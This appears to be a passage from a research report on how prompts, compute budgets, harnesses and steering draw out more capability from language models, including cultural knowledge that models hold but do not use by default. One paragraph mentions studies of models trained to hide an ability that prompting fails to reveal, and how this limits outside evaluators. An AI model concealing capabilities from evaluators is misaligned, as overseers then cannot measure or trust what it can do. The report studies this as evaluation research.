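| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small because their usual token limits are already high. *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of this research by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when the limit goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, but extra tokens still made almost no difference. AISI thinks more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

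The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely from model to model. The scoring also favours the models, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no indication of which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether it was right and 8.3 when it didn't; the latter is closer to the situation of a user without an answer key.

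### Why fixed limits understate newer models more

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 289 programming and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use rose roughly in proportion to that time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one.

An older model usually fails the long tasks anyway, so the limit costs it little. A newer model may be able to do them, and loses marks only because it runs out of tokens. Suppose a test has 60 tasks that take under 1 million tokens and 40 that take about 5 million. These numbers are invented:

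| Model | Short tasks it can do | Long tasks it can do | Score with a 1-million limit | Score with a 10-million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Newer | 55 | 30 | 55 | 85 |

The newer model seems only 5 points better than the older one with the lower limit, but it is 33 points better with the higher limit. The lower limit understates the older model's ability by 2 points and the newer one's by 30.

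The real results follow this pattern fairly well. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier, while later models generally kept improving as the limit rose. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only some benchmarks.

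AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, here the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in this estimate over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

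When McFadyen and colleagues split a budget between ten independent runs, newer models tended to gain less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short runs than with a single long one. In newer models, fixed limits hide mainly the ability to keep making progress on one long task.

Agents don't always use the budget they have. In experiments from June 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a poetry generator's poems please a hidden judge. The agent could request only a limited number of the judge's ratings. Two general changes together roughly doubled its score, regardless of the limit on ratings. One was a prompt that encouraged the agent to try very different ideas and told it that near-perfect results were possible. The other was a scaffold that started a fresh copy of the agent whenever it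 submitted an answer and gave the new copy its notes and results.

Neither change revealed the judge's preferences, so most of the improvement seems to come from the model's own ability. But the assurance that the task was solvable is useful information, and people with a new problem often can't give it. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, which the researchers designed to study this sort of optimisation, so performance may not double on other tasks.

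### The same model, thirty points apart

The clearest current example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves, and people can solve all the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a harness adapted to OpenAI's system. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a larger gap, scoring 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one.

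The organisation behind the benchmark describes the two harnesses in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account from September of the previous version of the model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

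| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The better results also cost less, because more reasoning led to fewer moves and therefore fewer calls to the model. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the standard harness but made little difference with the adapted one. If the model loses its earlier reasoning after each move, extra reasoning seems to make up for only part of the loss.

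OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. The adapted harness was necessary for that score, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The harness lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as a person playing the same games normally does, but doesn't supply the rules or any winning moves. A company that runs Astra without the harness shouldn't expect the same performance.

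The standard harness is also useful because it allows a like-for-like comparison between developers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that measure, with 81.2%. Neither figure for Astra is strictly default performance, because few people ask a chatbot to play such games.

### Is the gap shrinking or growing?

These results may mean that the gap is shrinking for simple questions and growing for long tasks. In Khan's tests, the best prompt added 7 points for GPT-4o mini, 9 for GPT-4o and only 2 for GPT-5. On long tasks, the difference between a small budget and a large one now amounts to many hours of human work.

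Part of this pattern arises because test scores have a maximum. A model that gets 97% of school mathematics problems right when given only the question can gain at most 3 points from any prompt. The same limit applies to long tasks. Between September and November, the difference between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 37 points to 30 because Astra's standard score rose while its adapted score could not rise any further. Time horizons have no maximum, so they better support the claim that the gap is growing, though so far only for cybersecurity.

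The evidence that the gap is shrinking comes from questions that are complete as written, but many real requests leave something out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz considers it very useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, and reports that most feedback has been negative. This is one reviewer's impression, though it fits the pumpkin example, where the missing information was the country. School mathematics tests leave nothing out, so they can't show whether the gap is closing for incomplete requests.

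### Why nobody can prove that a model has reached its ceiling

One success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, provided that it wasn't luck, but showing that it can't would mean ruling out every prompt, tool and budget. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens, far more than anyone could try. Asking the model for the best one doesn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will work best.

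A score that stops rising may reflect the limit of one method rather than the limit of the model. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget between ten separate runs and counted the best answer, the share of conversations with a good enough answer rose from 50% to 78%. Testing only longer runs would have underestimated the models. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, and they deliberately used simple methods that others could repeat.

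The model's own account is no better as evidence of what it can do. In the poetry experiments, one scaffold simply prompted the agent to keep working each time it submitted an answer. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent wrote that it had run out of useful ideas or could not improve further. On average, it had more than half of its allowance left at that point. The same model scored higher with other scaffolds.

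GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the maximum possible, but scores might again differ between harnesses on harder games.

Some abilities may not appear under any prompt that an evaluator thinks of, because training has suppressed them. In experiments with models that researchers trained to hide an ability, further training has recovered it more reliably than prompting. Evaluators outside the company that made a model often can't retrain it freely, so they have to rely on prompting. They can establish only that people with given skills and access did not get better performance from the model with a given amount of effort.

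## Cultural knowledge that models have but do not use by default

People who ask about daily life often leave out details that seem obvious to them, such as the country they live in. A model may have the right answer for Turkey but still give the American one because it doesn't connect the question with Turkey.

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 19 questions about feelings, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. Each question had an English version that began with a sentence such as "You live in Japan" and a version in the country's language that didn't name the country. Two fluent speakers of each language rated how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. For Chinese and Japanese, answers to the version that didn't name the country got lower ratings.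 For example, GPT-4 wrote in English that someone in Japan would feel nervous about confronting a friend in the friend's home, but wrote in Japanese that this would be fun and would deepen the friendship.

The study was small, and its models are long out of date. The translation may also have contributed, because the Japanese question translated "confronting" as *taiketsu*, which can mean a contest.

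### The explicit–implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the same contrast on a larger scale, with 11,974 test items in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each item offers two answers, and only the one that fits the user's country counts as correct.

The items come from four datasets. For the first, the researchers paired common names from each country with similarly popular American ones and asked which was most likely the user's. The second contains questions about which of two large cities the user most likely lives in. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the third, which covers food, drink, traditions and laws. The fourth comes from an existing benchmark, CulturalBench, and GPT-4o removed country names from its questions.

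As a formula, the localization gap for a country X is:

Gap = accuracy in English with "I live in X" − accuracy in the language of X with no country named

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
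| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya on Bengali, although its developer designed Aya to be multilingual. The smallest was 7 points, for GPT-4o on Turkish. Larger models generally had smaller gaps. The average gap was 35 points for the smaller Gemma model and 22 for the larger one.

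The team also tried a much weaker hint. They put one local word before the question, chosen at random from a dish, a currency, a city and an object. For Turkey, the words were "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" and "nazar", an amulet against the evil eye. This cut the average gap across all models and countries from 28 points to 15. GPT-4o's gap for Turkey fell from 7 points to 2.5, and Aya's for Bangladesh from 68 to 28. The word made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B on Bengali or Russian, where the gap was already small.

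For five of the seven models, a sentence stating only the user's language worked about as well as one naming the country. GPT-4o scored 77.6% with no hint, 88.5% with the language stated and 89.2% with the country stated. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models improved much less.

This is fairly good evidence that the larger models have knowledge they don't use. Aya's results need more caution, because naming the country raised its score by only 7 points in the experiment with the language hint, while its average gap in the main results was 30 points.

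### What the gap mixes together

About 60% of the items ask the model to guess the user's name or home city. These questions test whether a model can work out who is asking more than what it knows about a culture. Results for Gemma 2 9B show how much the choice of dataset matters:

| Dataset | Share of items (%) | No country stated (%) | Country stated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
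| Cities | 28 | 46.6 | 100.0 | 53.4 |
| Names | 32 | 55.2 | 91.4 | 36.2 |
| Written by o1-preview | 28 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 36.0 |
| CulturalBench | 11 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 14.0 |

Choosing between Chicago and Istanbul for someone who lives in Turkey takes only basic geography, so the perfect score on cities isn't surprising. The difference is much smaller on CulturalBench, perhaps because one option often looks more sensible even when the prompt doesn't name the country.

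The number of answer options also affects the size of this gap. With two options, Gemma 2 9B averaged 56% when it wasn't told the country and 89% when it was, a difference of 33 points. With five options, each from a different culture, it averaged 29% and 87%, a difference of 58 points. Most of this increase comes from guessing, which yields 50% with two options but only 20% with five. After the correction for guessing from earlier in the report, the two versions give similar estimates. The model gets about 11 or 12% of answers right beyond guessing when it isn't told the country, and about 80% when it is.

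The figures for the United States don't fit a simple division between Western and non-Western users. Averaged over the seven models, the gap was 35 points for Bangladesh, 30 for both France and the United States, 24 for Turkey and 22 for Russia. GPT-4o had its largest gap for the United States, where a model that always assumed an American user would have had none.

Refusals probably explain much of GPT-4o's result. Without a stated country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, and refusals count as wrong answers. If those rates held for the American items, GPT-4o refused about a third of them, which roughly matches its 34-point gap. Refusing to guess where a stranger lives is arguably the best response. But Llama 3.1 70B almost never refused and still had a 43-point gap. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that an English question is only weak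 evidence that the user is American, because people use English all over the world.

For the other four countries, the measure compares an English prompt that names the country with a local-language prompt that doesn't, so it changes two things at once. A model that is worse at Bengali will therefore show a gap even if it infers that the user is probably Bangladeshi. The researchers also translated the prompts that name the country, but their formula for the gap doesn't use those translations.

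*The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates a model's skill in a language from its access to local knowledge by also asking questions unrelated to culture. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of these general questions correctly in English and 65% in Turkish. On questions about life in Turkey, it scores 60% in English and 55% in Turkish. Switching to Turkish lowers its score by 15 points on general questions but only 5 on local ones. After adjusting for its weaker Turkish, the model has a 10-point advantage on local knowledge when asked in Turkish.

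This hidden advantage appeared in nearly all settings in tests of about 80 models in 13 places. Some of the gap that Veselovsky and colleagues found may therefore reflect the models' weak Turkish or Bengali rather than a failure to recognise the user's country. Weak language ability can't explain the American results, because both prompts are in English.

### Recognising the country but using the wrong units

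Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, kept every conversation in English and changed only the hints about the user's country. In their dataset, CAPRI, a user from one of ten countries chats with a bot about a picture and then asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. An answer counts as correct if it uses that country's unit, even if the number is wrong.

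The hints are details that come up in ordinary conversation. A French user might be called Antoine and give a phone number in the French format, while an American might mention an American shop. The researchers compared conversations with no hints, one hint, two hints and an explicit statement such as "I am from France". In a separate test, they asked the models to name the user's country.

The models tested were Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, three sizes of its open-weight Gemma 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and Meta's older Llama 3.2 11B. Most are fairly recent, but none was among the strongest available.

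With one hint, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. The choice of units improved much more slowly. Without hints, 30 to 60% of answers used the right unit, and even after two hints the models chose the right unit much less often than the right country. Stating the user's country outright narrowed this difference for every model except Llama.

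The prompt had already told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so not knowing that units mattered can't fully explain their errors. Letting them reason before answering helped, and telling them to infer the user's background first helped more. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country.

This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the localization gap is. Someone who knew neither the user's country nor its units could have written that instruction, so the model must have supplied both. In the default condition, it had both facts but didn't combine them.

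Smaller models benefited less. Miao and colleagues searched the written reasoning for places where a model explicitly used the inferred country to choose its answer. With the instruction, the search found this in 93% of cases for the largest Gemma 4 model and 3% for the smallest. The search relied on words such as "so" and "therefore" and missed some reasoning that made the connection without them.

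The team also asked people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot's role. These participants used the right unit in 91% of conversations, which suggests that the hints were clear enough. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded participants who got most of their answers wrong.

The models' defaults were only partly American. When asked to name a country without any hints, the models most often declined, but the United States was the most common guess. Qwen3-VL 32B chose it 94% of the time. Yet the same models usually gave measurements in metric units, which suit most of the world but not Americans. For prices, however, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite always used dollars when it had no hints, and the other models behaved similarly.

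Writing in another language reduced the problem with prices but didn't remove it. In a small test of Qwen3-VL 32B in Korean, French and Portuguese, the model easily identified the user's country from the language alone. It still answered in US dollars 29% of the time without other hints and 5% of the time with them.

### Questions with no stated place

*Location Not Found* covers some stronger models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Its benchmark, LocQA, asks 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the emergency phone number or the start date of the tax year. The researchers translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and place, for a total of 2,156 items. The models had to write their own answers, and the language of the question was the only clue to the user's location.

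An answer that is right for the United States may also be right elsewhere. The legal drinking age in the dataset is 21 for both the United States and Indonesia, so "21" is no sign of bias when the question is in Indonesian. The measure of American bias therefore subtracts these coincidences:

US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share of local answers that match the American one

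Across the 11 non-English languages, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, for an average bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

Not all of these responses would mislead the user:

| What the response did | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Gave the correct local answer but added the American one | 17.5 |
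| Chose an answer valid in the United States and some of the language's countries, but not others | 8.7 |
| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5 |
| Used the United States only as a comparison | 1.4 |

When a user asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the United States Constitution, which is plainly a bad answer. When a user asked in Korean for "my international phone code", another model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. The list included the right answer, but the American code was unnecessary.

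The bias measure counts both responses in the same way. It also tends to give long answers higher scores, because a response that lists several countries has more chances to include the United States, while the expected 26% is based on one answer per question. This partly explains why models trained to follow instructions had a stronger American bias than base models. They listed more answers, and bias rose closely with the number of answers (r = 0.95). The extra answers still favoured the United States over other countries, so the bias is real, but the 24 points are not an error rate.

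*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for requests for information, treats such answers more leniently. If the user hasn't indicated a country, its scoring rules penalise a response that presents American laws, agencies or prices as universal, but pass one that clearly labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules. A list of phone codes that names each country would probably be acceptable under these rules.

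The American bias also depended on the subject. It was 30 points for questions about the state and its institutions, 5 for law, and 7 for leisure and culture, where the models instead favoured the larger countries among those that share a language.

This second bias appeared throughout the benchmark. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. An Australian who asks for the emergency number without naming a country can therefore have the same problem as a South African.

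Naming the place doesn't remove every American answer. When the researchers named it, American answers made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes in more accurate models. They interpret this as a persistent American default. But a more accurate model can give fewer wrong American answers overall even if they make up a larger share of its mistakes.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests may understate how strongly a model's cultural default affects ordinary use. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well Llama, Gemma and Qwen models matched documented social norms in five English-speaking countries and 70 others. When the models chose from a list, Llama did 7.9 points better on the English-speaking countries and Qwen did 11.2 points better, while Gemma did 1.4 points worse. When they wrote freely, all three did better on the English-speaking countries, by 22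 to 26 points.

The models recognised local norms more often than they produced them. Even when the prompt named the country and the model chose the right multiple-choice option, its open-ended answer to the same question matched that option in only 65% of cases for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen.

Models still fail on some questions that leave nothing out. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers rewrote vague Korean questions about pictures to make them explicit. Gaps in cultural knowledge accounted for 12.7% of errors on the original questions and 19.0% on the rewritten ones. These are shares of the errors in each set, so the increase doesn't mean that clearer questions caused more cultural errors. One picture showed orange bags beside a country road, which models identified as safety markers or wasp traps. Korean drivers would know that the bags contain sand for snowy roads.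 A better prompt may not help here, because the models may not have the knowledge.

### Religion in everyday advice

A good answer is easy to define for emergency numbers and units of measurement. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They asked 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion, on topics such as grief, marriage, forgiveness and the meaning of life. An answer got full marks if it referred at all to a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader.

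The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. The models almost certainly had relevant knowledge, since any of them could presumably describe what various faiths teach about forgiveness. But the researchers didn't repeat the questions with a request for religious perspectives, so the study measures only the models' default answers, not an elicitation gap.

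In a survey, 1,125 Americans each rated ten questions from a pool of 343 on whether they expected an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was around the middle of the scale, which meant "maybe." More religious people expected such references more often.

The researchers then built the benchmark from the 150 questions on which the models and respondents differed most, so the low score overstates how far models fall short on personal questions in general. The survey also asked what respondents would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which may differ from what they want from a chatbot.

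Some examples show how uncertain the standard is. GPT-5.4 answered the benchmark question "How old is the universe?" with about 13.8 billion years. Wingate and colleagues present this as an omission because it leaves out religious accounts of creation, though many people would consider the answer complete. In another example, GPT-5.4 advised a user who regretted past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, yet they present the answer as having no religious content.

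The case for mentioning religion is stronger when someone asks how to cope with a death. Most people in the world identify with a religion, and many turn to prayer or clergy at such times. A model that suggests a therapist and a friend but never a priest or an imam favors secular help over religious help. On the other hand, every answer leaves something out, unrequested religious advice can feel like preaching, and a religious user can ask for it in a few words. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could mention religion as one option or ask whether the user would like that perspective, though they don't want religion in every answer.

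This disagreement is about the scoring rule rather than the model. Without an agreed rule, we can't say how much an answer improves when the user mentions a faith. All the survey respondents were American, so the survey also can't show what people in Indonesia or Nigeria would expect. The mismatch is between the models and part of the American public, which again doesn't fit a division between Western and non-Western users.

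### Metaphors that lean towards different countries

Researchers can measure which culture a model's default most resembles even in creative writing, which also has no single right answer. *Metaphors We Compute By* used 600 metaphors from a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. The model completed sentences such as "Time is like ..." 20 times for each combination of five concepts and six conditions. Five conditions named a country, and one named none. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged these lists for each condition and compared the distances between the averages.

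| Concept | Default closer to the United States than to | Default closer to another country than to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

The table lists only statistically significant differences. The results for time and death are the strongest, while those for success and freedom only just reached the usual threshold. With 20 comparisons, at least one such result could easily be due to chance. All the metaphors were in English, which may have shifted the default towards the United States.

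### How far the results apply to current models

No published test of this kind seems to cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The newest leading models in the studies above are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear only in the religion benchmark. For questions with a correct local answer, the newest leading models tested are from the generation of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

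Among older models, larger ones had smaller localization gaps and did better on CAPRI when told to consider the user's background, but they also had a stronger American bias on LocQA. These findings may be compatible, because a model that adds the American answer to the correct local one does better on a test that rewards the local answer but worse on a test that counts every American answer.

Current models also usually reason before answering. Reasoning improved the choice of units in CAPRI even without special instructions, which is a reason to expect some progress. But LocQA already included reasoning models, and one of them, Grok 4, had the strongest American bias of all the models tested.

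## Missing knowledge or failed retrieval: evidence from inside the models

A model that gives a poor answer about life in Korea may never have learned the relevant fact, or it may have learned the fact and failed to use it. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* that missing knowledge calls for more data or training, while better elicitation may be enough when the knowledge is present but unused. A few extra words in the prompt, or a small change to the model, can fix failed retrieval.

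A model that identifies a user as Korean but still quotes a price in dollars has almost certainly failed to retrieve its knowledge of the won. The models that mistook bags of road sand for wasp traps probably lacked the knowledge to identify them. Most cases are less clear, because both failures can produce the same wrong answer. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. This requires the model's weights, so their results come from open-weight models, mostly small ones, and not from the leading commercial systems.

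### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Here *h* stands for a model's internal state, the list of numbers that it holds for a token at a given layer.

A **linear probe** is a simple formula that predicts something from the internal state. To build one for ten cultures, researchers record the internal states for texts whose culture they know, then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* for each culture *c*. The probe predicts the culture with the highest score:

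score(*c*) = *w*_c · *h* + *b*_c

If the probe does well on texts it wasn't fitted on, the internal state contains information about culture. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may rely on something trivial, such as the spelling of a name.

A **steering vector** changes the internal state instead of only measuring it. Researchers average the internal states from prompts with some property, subtract the average from prompts without it, and add the difference *v* while the model is answering:

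*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. If the answers change, the vector caused the change, which a probe can't establish. But the vector may alter several things at once, and its success doesn't prove that the model normally works this way.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often responds to just one thing, such as olive oil, whereas a single number in the internal state usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers can see which features are active and strengthen them. The labels they give features are interpretations, and some features still mix several meanings.

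### Gods and heroes in 18 models

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) looked for the point where models lose cultural knowledge. They chose mythology because folklorists have long catalogued the same roles, or motifs, across cultures. For 27 motifs, they listed a name from each of ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. The god of war, for example, is Ares in the Greek list, Turisas in the Finnish and Hachiman in the Japanese.

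They tested 18 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 34 billion parameters, including some from 2026, in three ways:

- **Probe:** The model processed a sentence such as "Turisas embodies the role of god of war", which doesn't mention Finland. A probe then predicted the culture from the internal state at the name.
- **Selection:** The model had to pick the Finnish god of war from the ten traditions' names for that role.
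- **Production:** The model had to give the name without any options. The researchers asked in five wordings and counted the name as known if at least three produced it.

Guessing would give 0.10 on the probe and selection tests. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Probe | Selection | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
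| Phi-4 14B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The researchers then sorted every name into one of four classes, according to whether the probe identified its culture and whether the model produced it:

| Class | Probe | Production | Share of names, by model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | right | right | 5–24 |
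| Decoding-suppressed | right | wrong | 51–76 |
| Surface luck | wrong | right | 0–6 |
| Representationally flat | wrong | wrong | 10–33 |

The decoding-suppressed class was the largest in every model, averaging a 65% share. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but lose the right name when turning their internal state into words. On this view, developers should work on the output, for instance by training models to answer cultural questions, because more pre-training on text from under-represented cultures would mostly address a part of the model that already works.

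They also swapped internal states between prompts about different cultures. Swaps in the last quarter of the layers had the largest effect on which culture's name the model preferred. But the last layers prepare the next word whatever the subject, so one would expect a late effect even if the model had never learned the right name.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

The mythology study's main weakness is that its probe starts from the name. It tests whether "Turisas" leads to Finland, while the production test checks whether the model can produce "Turisas" when given Finland and war. People can often do only the first, which is easier. Someone who knows nothing about Finnish mythology may still guess from the spelling that Väinämöinen is Finnish, but couldn't name him when asked for a Finnish hero.

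Spelling explains much of the probes' success. A program that looked only at short sequences of letters in the names identified the culture 60% of the time. The probes averaged 79%, but the one for the smallest Gemma 4 model was not significantly better than the program. A name may therefore be in the decoding-suppressed class only because it looks Finnish. If the model never learned who Turisas was, the remedy is to train it on more text about Finnish mythology.

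Selection has the same weakness as the rakı question. The options come from ten different traditions, so a model can pick out the Finnish god of war by choosing the name that looks Finnish. The test would be better if all ten names were Finnish.

On average, accuracy falls steadily from probe to selection to production, but the newer models don't follow this pattern. Five of the 18 models selected the right name more often than their probes identified the right culture. Gemma 4 31B selected the right name 95% of the time, while its probe was right 69% of the time. The probe score is therefore not an upper limit on what a model represents.

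Some answers may have been marked wrong because of problems in the answer key. The key gives Apollo as the Greek sun god, so a model that answers "Helios" gets no credit, although the same key lists Helios under the origin of the sun. For the thunder god's weapon, the key gives the god Zeus as the Greek answer but the weapon itself, the vajra, as the Indian answer. In at least five motifs, the Greek and Roman names are identical, which probably partly explains why 49% of the mistakes on Roman selection questions were choices of the Greek counterpart.

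The open answers look more like guesses than a habit of defaulting to Zeus or Jupiter. When a model got a name wrong in all five wordings, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. A model that knew the right name but had a strong habit of substituting a Greek one would presumably repeat itself more.

The same study contains better evidence of failed retrieval. For twelve models, the researchers collected answers to ten English wordings of each question. At least one wording produced the right name in 45% of cases, but six or more did so in only 17%. A model that produces an unusual name once has probably learned it, although the scoring accepted any answer that contained the name, and some correct answers may have been luck. These figures suggest that the models had learned but couldn't reliably produce roughly a quarter of the names, a substantial share but far below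 65%. In the other 55% of cases, none of the ten wordings produced the name, so the models either hadn't learned it or needed a stronger cue.

The researchers also turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3.6 models. With reasoning on, a model might recall more names by listing Finnish gods before answering.

### Adding a vector in place of the country

Steering tests retrieval more directly, because it changes the model's answers without adding any words to the prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024. For each country, they collected questions for which the model chose the local answer only when the prompt included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey." They averaged the model's internal states with and without that sentence and used the difference as a steering vector. They then added this vector at a single layer while the model answered questions that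 named no country. Steering began to work at about layer 19 of 42.

| Dataset | No country named (%) | Steered (%) | Country named (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46.6 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 76 |
| Names | 55.2 | 73.4 | 91.4 | 50 |
| Written by o1-preview | 48.4 | 61.4 | 84.4 | 36 |
| CulturalBench | 74.2 | 79.3 | 88.2 | 36 |

The last column is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from naming the country. This ratio is lowest for the two datasets that come closest to testing cultural knowledge. It also varied by country, from 19% for France to 76% for Russia.

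A vector built only from questions about people's names did at least as well on all four datasets. It can hardly contain facts about Turkish food or law, so when it improves answers about them, the facts must come from the model. This is fairly strong evidence of failed retrieval, at least for questions with two answer options.

Because the model chose between two options, one of them always American, the vector might simply push it away from the American answer. In support of this, an average of the other countries' vectors, which included nothing specific to Turkey, raised accuracy for Turkey from 55.9% to 68.0%. But the researchers found a similar improvement when they repeated that experiment with options from several cultures, so avoiding American answers can't be the whole explanation.

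Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on other tests, by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA losses seemed larger in categories such as superstitions, stereotypes and fiction, and very small in health, economics and science. The vector evidently changes more than the model's assumption about the user's country. It may disturb a broader set of English-language and American assumptions that the model relies on for other tasks.

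### Using features to find latent knowledge

Khanuja and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to work out which countries a model knows more about than its answers suggest. They studied two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, using 4,334 statements about 22 countries. For each feature, they calculated how much its activity *A* reveals about the country *C*, a quantity called mutual information:

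*I*(*A*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) log [*P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*c*))]

The sum runs over all combinations of activity level and country. A feature that is equally active for every country scores zero. The informative features included one for olives and olive oil, which Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared, and one for tea, which was most active for England, China and Turkey.

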